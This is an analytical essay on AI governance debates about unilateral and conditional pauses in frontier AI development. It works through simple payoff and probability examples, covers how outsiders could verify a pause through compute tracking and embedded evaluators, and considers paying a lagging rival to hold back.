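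Moral principles play a large part in the dispute. But most of the recommendations also depend on a prediction about how rivals would respond.

| Who | What to do | What rivals would do |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Seek a global pause; failing that, keep careful companies in front | Careless ones would carry on and win if careful ones quit |
| Buterin | Reject Plan C | They are just as sure of being the good side, and would race for the same reason |
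| Irving | Pause, and resume if nobody follows | Some might follow |
| Lifland | Pause in the United States, negotiate, and resume slowly if China insists on racing | China might take an American halt as a sign of seriousness |
| Amodei | Lead, and set an example | They would copy good practices that attract staff and customers |

#### Would the careless carry on?

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a newsletter article sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) gives an economic version of Alexander's argument. Monitoring and delays cost money, and only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then have to take more risks.

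The claim that leading developers would lose their lead by pausing is plausible if the followers can advance without them. If the followers rely on copying the leaders' models, a pause would slow them too. The claim also depends on the pause being permanent, or at least long enough for the followers to catch up.

Plan C would be hard to carry out because the careful companies would have to know when the "last possible moment" was. If they were six months ahead but thought they were four months ahead, they would give up two months of safety work needlessly, and if they thought they were eight months ahead, a careless rival would get there first. The companies would need good information about their lead when the most important systems are likely to be secret, as Axios's reporting on internal models suggests.

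Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that a global pause is uncertain and that much of the hope may lie in Plan C, but he doubts that calls to stop harm Plan C much. If every careful company and researcher left at once, careless ones would take over. But if only a few left and explained why, he expects they would on balance help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

#### Would rivals copy the example or the race?

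Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to racing, even if its supporters describe it thoughtfully, because a group that believes it is the good side accelerates so that the bad side can't get there first. He applies a test from Alexander's own earlier writing by asking whether the world would be better if everyone behaved this way. Every developer can think itself the careful one, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders who distrusted someone else's project. If rivals reason the same way, one developer's plan to build a lead for safety gives the others a reason to build one too.

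Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible, and denies that he wants to rush to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Altman's quick promise of evaluators fits this account. But recruits and customers reward only what they can see, and customers may not reward a company for delaying its next model.

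Alexander replied to Buterin that he had always preferred a mutual pause. He objected only to demanding that the better side surrender if bargaining failed, which he compared to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead imagines that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a citizens' militia plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

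The comparisons differ in whether anyone can stop both sides. In Alexander's, Ukraine has no higher authority that could disarm Russia, while in Pace's, the Mexican government could in principle disarm both armed groups. American AI companies are closer to Pace's case, because Congress could restrain them all, but the United States and China are closer to Alexander's. A company that cites a domestic rival as its reason to race should therefore support a law that binds both. Amodei's November proposals include such a law, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself.

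#### How much time would a pause have to buy?

Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a domestic slowdown would be too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies start again, but go only as fast as they had to.

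Amodei is more hopeful about how quickly researchers could learn to control AI, but the extra year or two he wants is still longer than the 6-to-12-month lead he thinks American companies usually have. For them to take that long without falling behind, Chinese developers would have to slow down too, whether because of an agreement, export controls, or having less American work to copy.

### What a conditional pause would reveal

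In a conditional pause, one developer stops alone and starts again if others do not follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander's case fails against this kind of pause. The company would stay open and move its researchers to alignment work and products, so it could keep earning money. It could first define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others joined.

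Suppose that A and B are racing, with the payoffs in the trust dilemma at the start. A mutual race is worth 2 to each, a mutual halt 4, and holding back alone 0. If A stopped for good, it would need more than a 50% chance that B would follow. Suppose instead that A stops for a tenth of the race and resumes if B has not stopped by then. If A's loss is proportional to the length of the pause, failure leaves it with 1.8 instead of 2. With p as the chance that B follows, the attempt pays when

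4p + 1.8(1 − p) > 2,

which is true if p is above about 9%. A small chance of success is enough because A has limited what it can lose.

This test works only while a short delay does A little harm. Once AI does most AI research, a few weeks might decide the race, and even a brief pause could hurt A almost as much as stopping for good. A developer that wants to test its rivals should therefore do it early.

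A's pause also changes B's choice, because B can race alone only until A resumes. B is therefore choosing between a mutual halt and a mutual race. Even if B would most like to race alone, it has a reason to stop, provided that A can detect cheating and the pause is too short for B to win during it.

A would learn something from the result either way. While A races, a rival that is willing to stop behaves just like one that is determined to continue, so A can't tell which kind B is by watching it. Suppose A thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and expects that a willing rival would stop within three months 70% of the time, while a determined one would appear to stop 10% of the time. If B appears to stop, A's estimate of the chance that B is willing rises from 50% to about 88%. If B carries on, it falls to 25%.

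That last figure is not zero, because even a willing rival may fail to stop. It may not believe that A has really paused, its lawyers may object, or it may fear a third developer. A failed pause by one American company would be even weaker evidence about China, whose leaders might respond only if the whole American industry stopped.

A rival's pause can also be misleading. A rival that has just had an accident may stop for a reason unrelated to A, or it may announce a pause in large training runs while moving its researchers to small experiments. Irving points out that companies are not used to acting on such ambiguous evidence. Persuading a company to pause conditionally is therefore harder in one way than persuading it to pause outright, because it must also promise to judge what its rivals' behavior means.

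A could reduce the ambiguity by announcing at the outset what it had stopped, for how long, what would count as the rival following, and who would decide. Anthropic's six-week delay had no such terms. It will end in January or later, when Anthropic is satisfied with its own precautions, so OpenAI's actions in the meantime won't clearly show whether it would slow down too.

### What outsiders could check

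Verification is checking whether another party is keeping a promise of restraint. It is easiest for large, expensive activities.

| What a pause might limit | What could show a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Use of chips and electricity; records of computing jobs | Serving customers uses the same machines |
| Total computing power | Chip sales; inspections of data centers | Smuggled or rented chips; more efficient methods |
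| Perplexity | Tests of the model before reinforcement learning | Misses later training; companies use private test data |
| New algorithms and small experiments | Evaluators inside the company | Needs little equipment and looks like permitted research |

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a mutual pause points out that both countries could pause training and keep running the models they already have. They would give up much less this way, but their data centers would stay busy, so an inspector could not verify the pause just by checking whether the power was off.

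Inspectors could look for pretraining runs by checking how the chips work together. In a pretraining run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data as one system, while small groups of chips can handle customers' questions separately. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of its training producing answers, just as it does for customers.

#### Why computing power is not enough

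Kaplan wrote that recent gains in AI ability have come more from better algorithms than from additional computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. An agreement that covered only runs above that size would have missed them. Outside estimates of the computing used were usually too high, so a rival relying on them would have overestimated how much Anthropic needed.

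Any fixed limit on computing power also weakens with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, a model that takes 16,000 chips today will take 1,000 in two years. A developer could find those methods during a pause in large training runs, then make a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed. Irving would let a company choose whether its pause covers only large runs or also small-scale research on capabilities. The broader pause would slow progress more but be much harder for others to confirm.

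An invented example shows how much the quality of a check matters. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will keep a promise to pause. A check on large runs catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest developers. After a clean report, A's confidence in B rises to about 90%, well above the two-thirds A needs to pause in the trust dilemma. A check on small experiments catches only 30% of cheats and wrongly flags 20% of honest developers. A clean report then raises A's confidence to just 53%, so A would still race.

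#### People on the inside

Embedded evaluators could detect much that satellites and electricity meters can't. They could read research plans, check which computing jobs were running, and notice if a team that had supposedly moved to safety work was still improving the next model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and names the research organization METR as a possible evaluator.

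To reassure a rival, evaluators must tell outsiders whether a company has kept its promise, but without revealing how its models work. Revealing too much would spread the methods that the pause was meant to hold back. Evaluators would also need the freedom to report bad news about a company, even though the company could end their access. A law requiring every leading developer to admit them would help, because a company could not then shut them out for criticizing it.

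The United States and China would find it hard to check each other's AI projects. Each would suspect the other's evaluators of spying, and either government could hide a second project from them. A first agreement would therefore probably have to cover chips and large training runs, which outsiders can check with less access to secrets. It would leave algorithmic research largely unchecked, so the two countries could trust it only if they thought nobody could win the race to AGI with small experiments alone.

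### Paying a laggard to hold back

Checks can show whether a rival has stopped, but they don't give it a reason to stop. A laggard that expects to lose everything may prefer to gamble on a dangerous system. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed* with a third author, have also modeled a pact in which the leader shares technology with a laggard that holds back.

The simplified version of the laggard's choice from earlier shows how both sides could gain. If the laggard deploys, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. If each state finds losing 80% as bad as a disaster, the laggard's expected loss from deploying is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. That is less than the certain loss of 0.8 from waiting, so it deploys.

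To prevent this, the leader must offer the laggard technology worth more than 0.2. If the laggard gambled, the leader would lose 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.44 on average. So a deal worth between 0.2 and 0.44 would leave both better off, even if the leader lost as much from the deal as the laggard gained.

The leader has to be able to tell that the laggard is holding back, and the laggard has to believe that the leader will keep providing what it promised in return. If the leader shares its methods, it can't take that knowledge back, and a laggard that learned them and then resumed development would be a stronger rival than before. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing in stages, or by offering access to its AI as a service that it could cut off. Offering a service is safer for the leader but leaves the laggard dependent on the leader's goodwill.

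Such a pact would conflict with current American policy toward China. Amodei fears authoritarian control of AI, so he might consider the reward itself dangerous. Chips might be a more acceptable reward than algorithms, because the United States could stop deliveries if China broke its promise. But Beijing has already limited imports of such chips, so it might not value them much.
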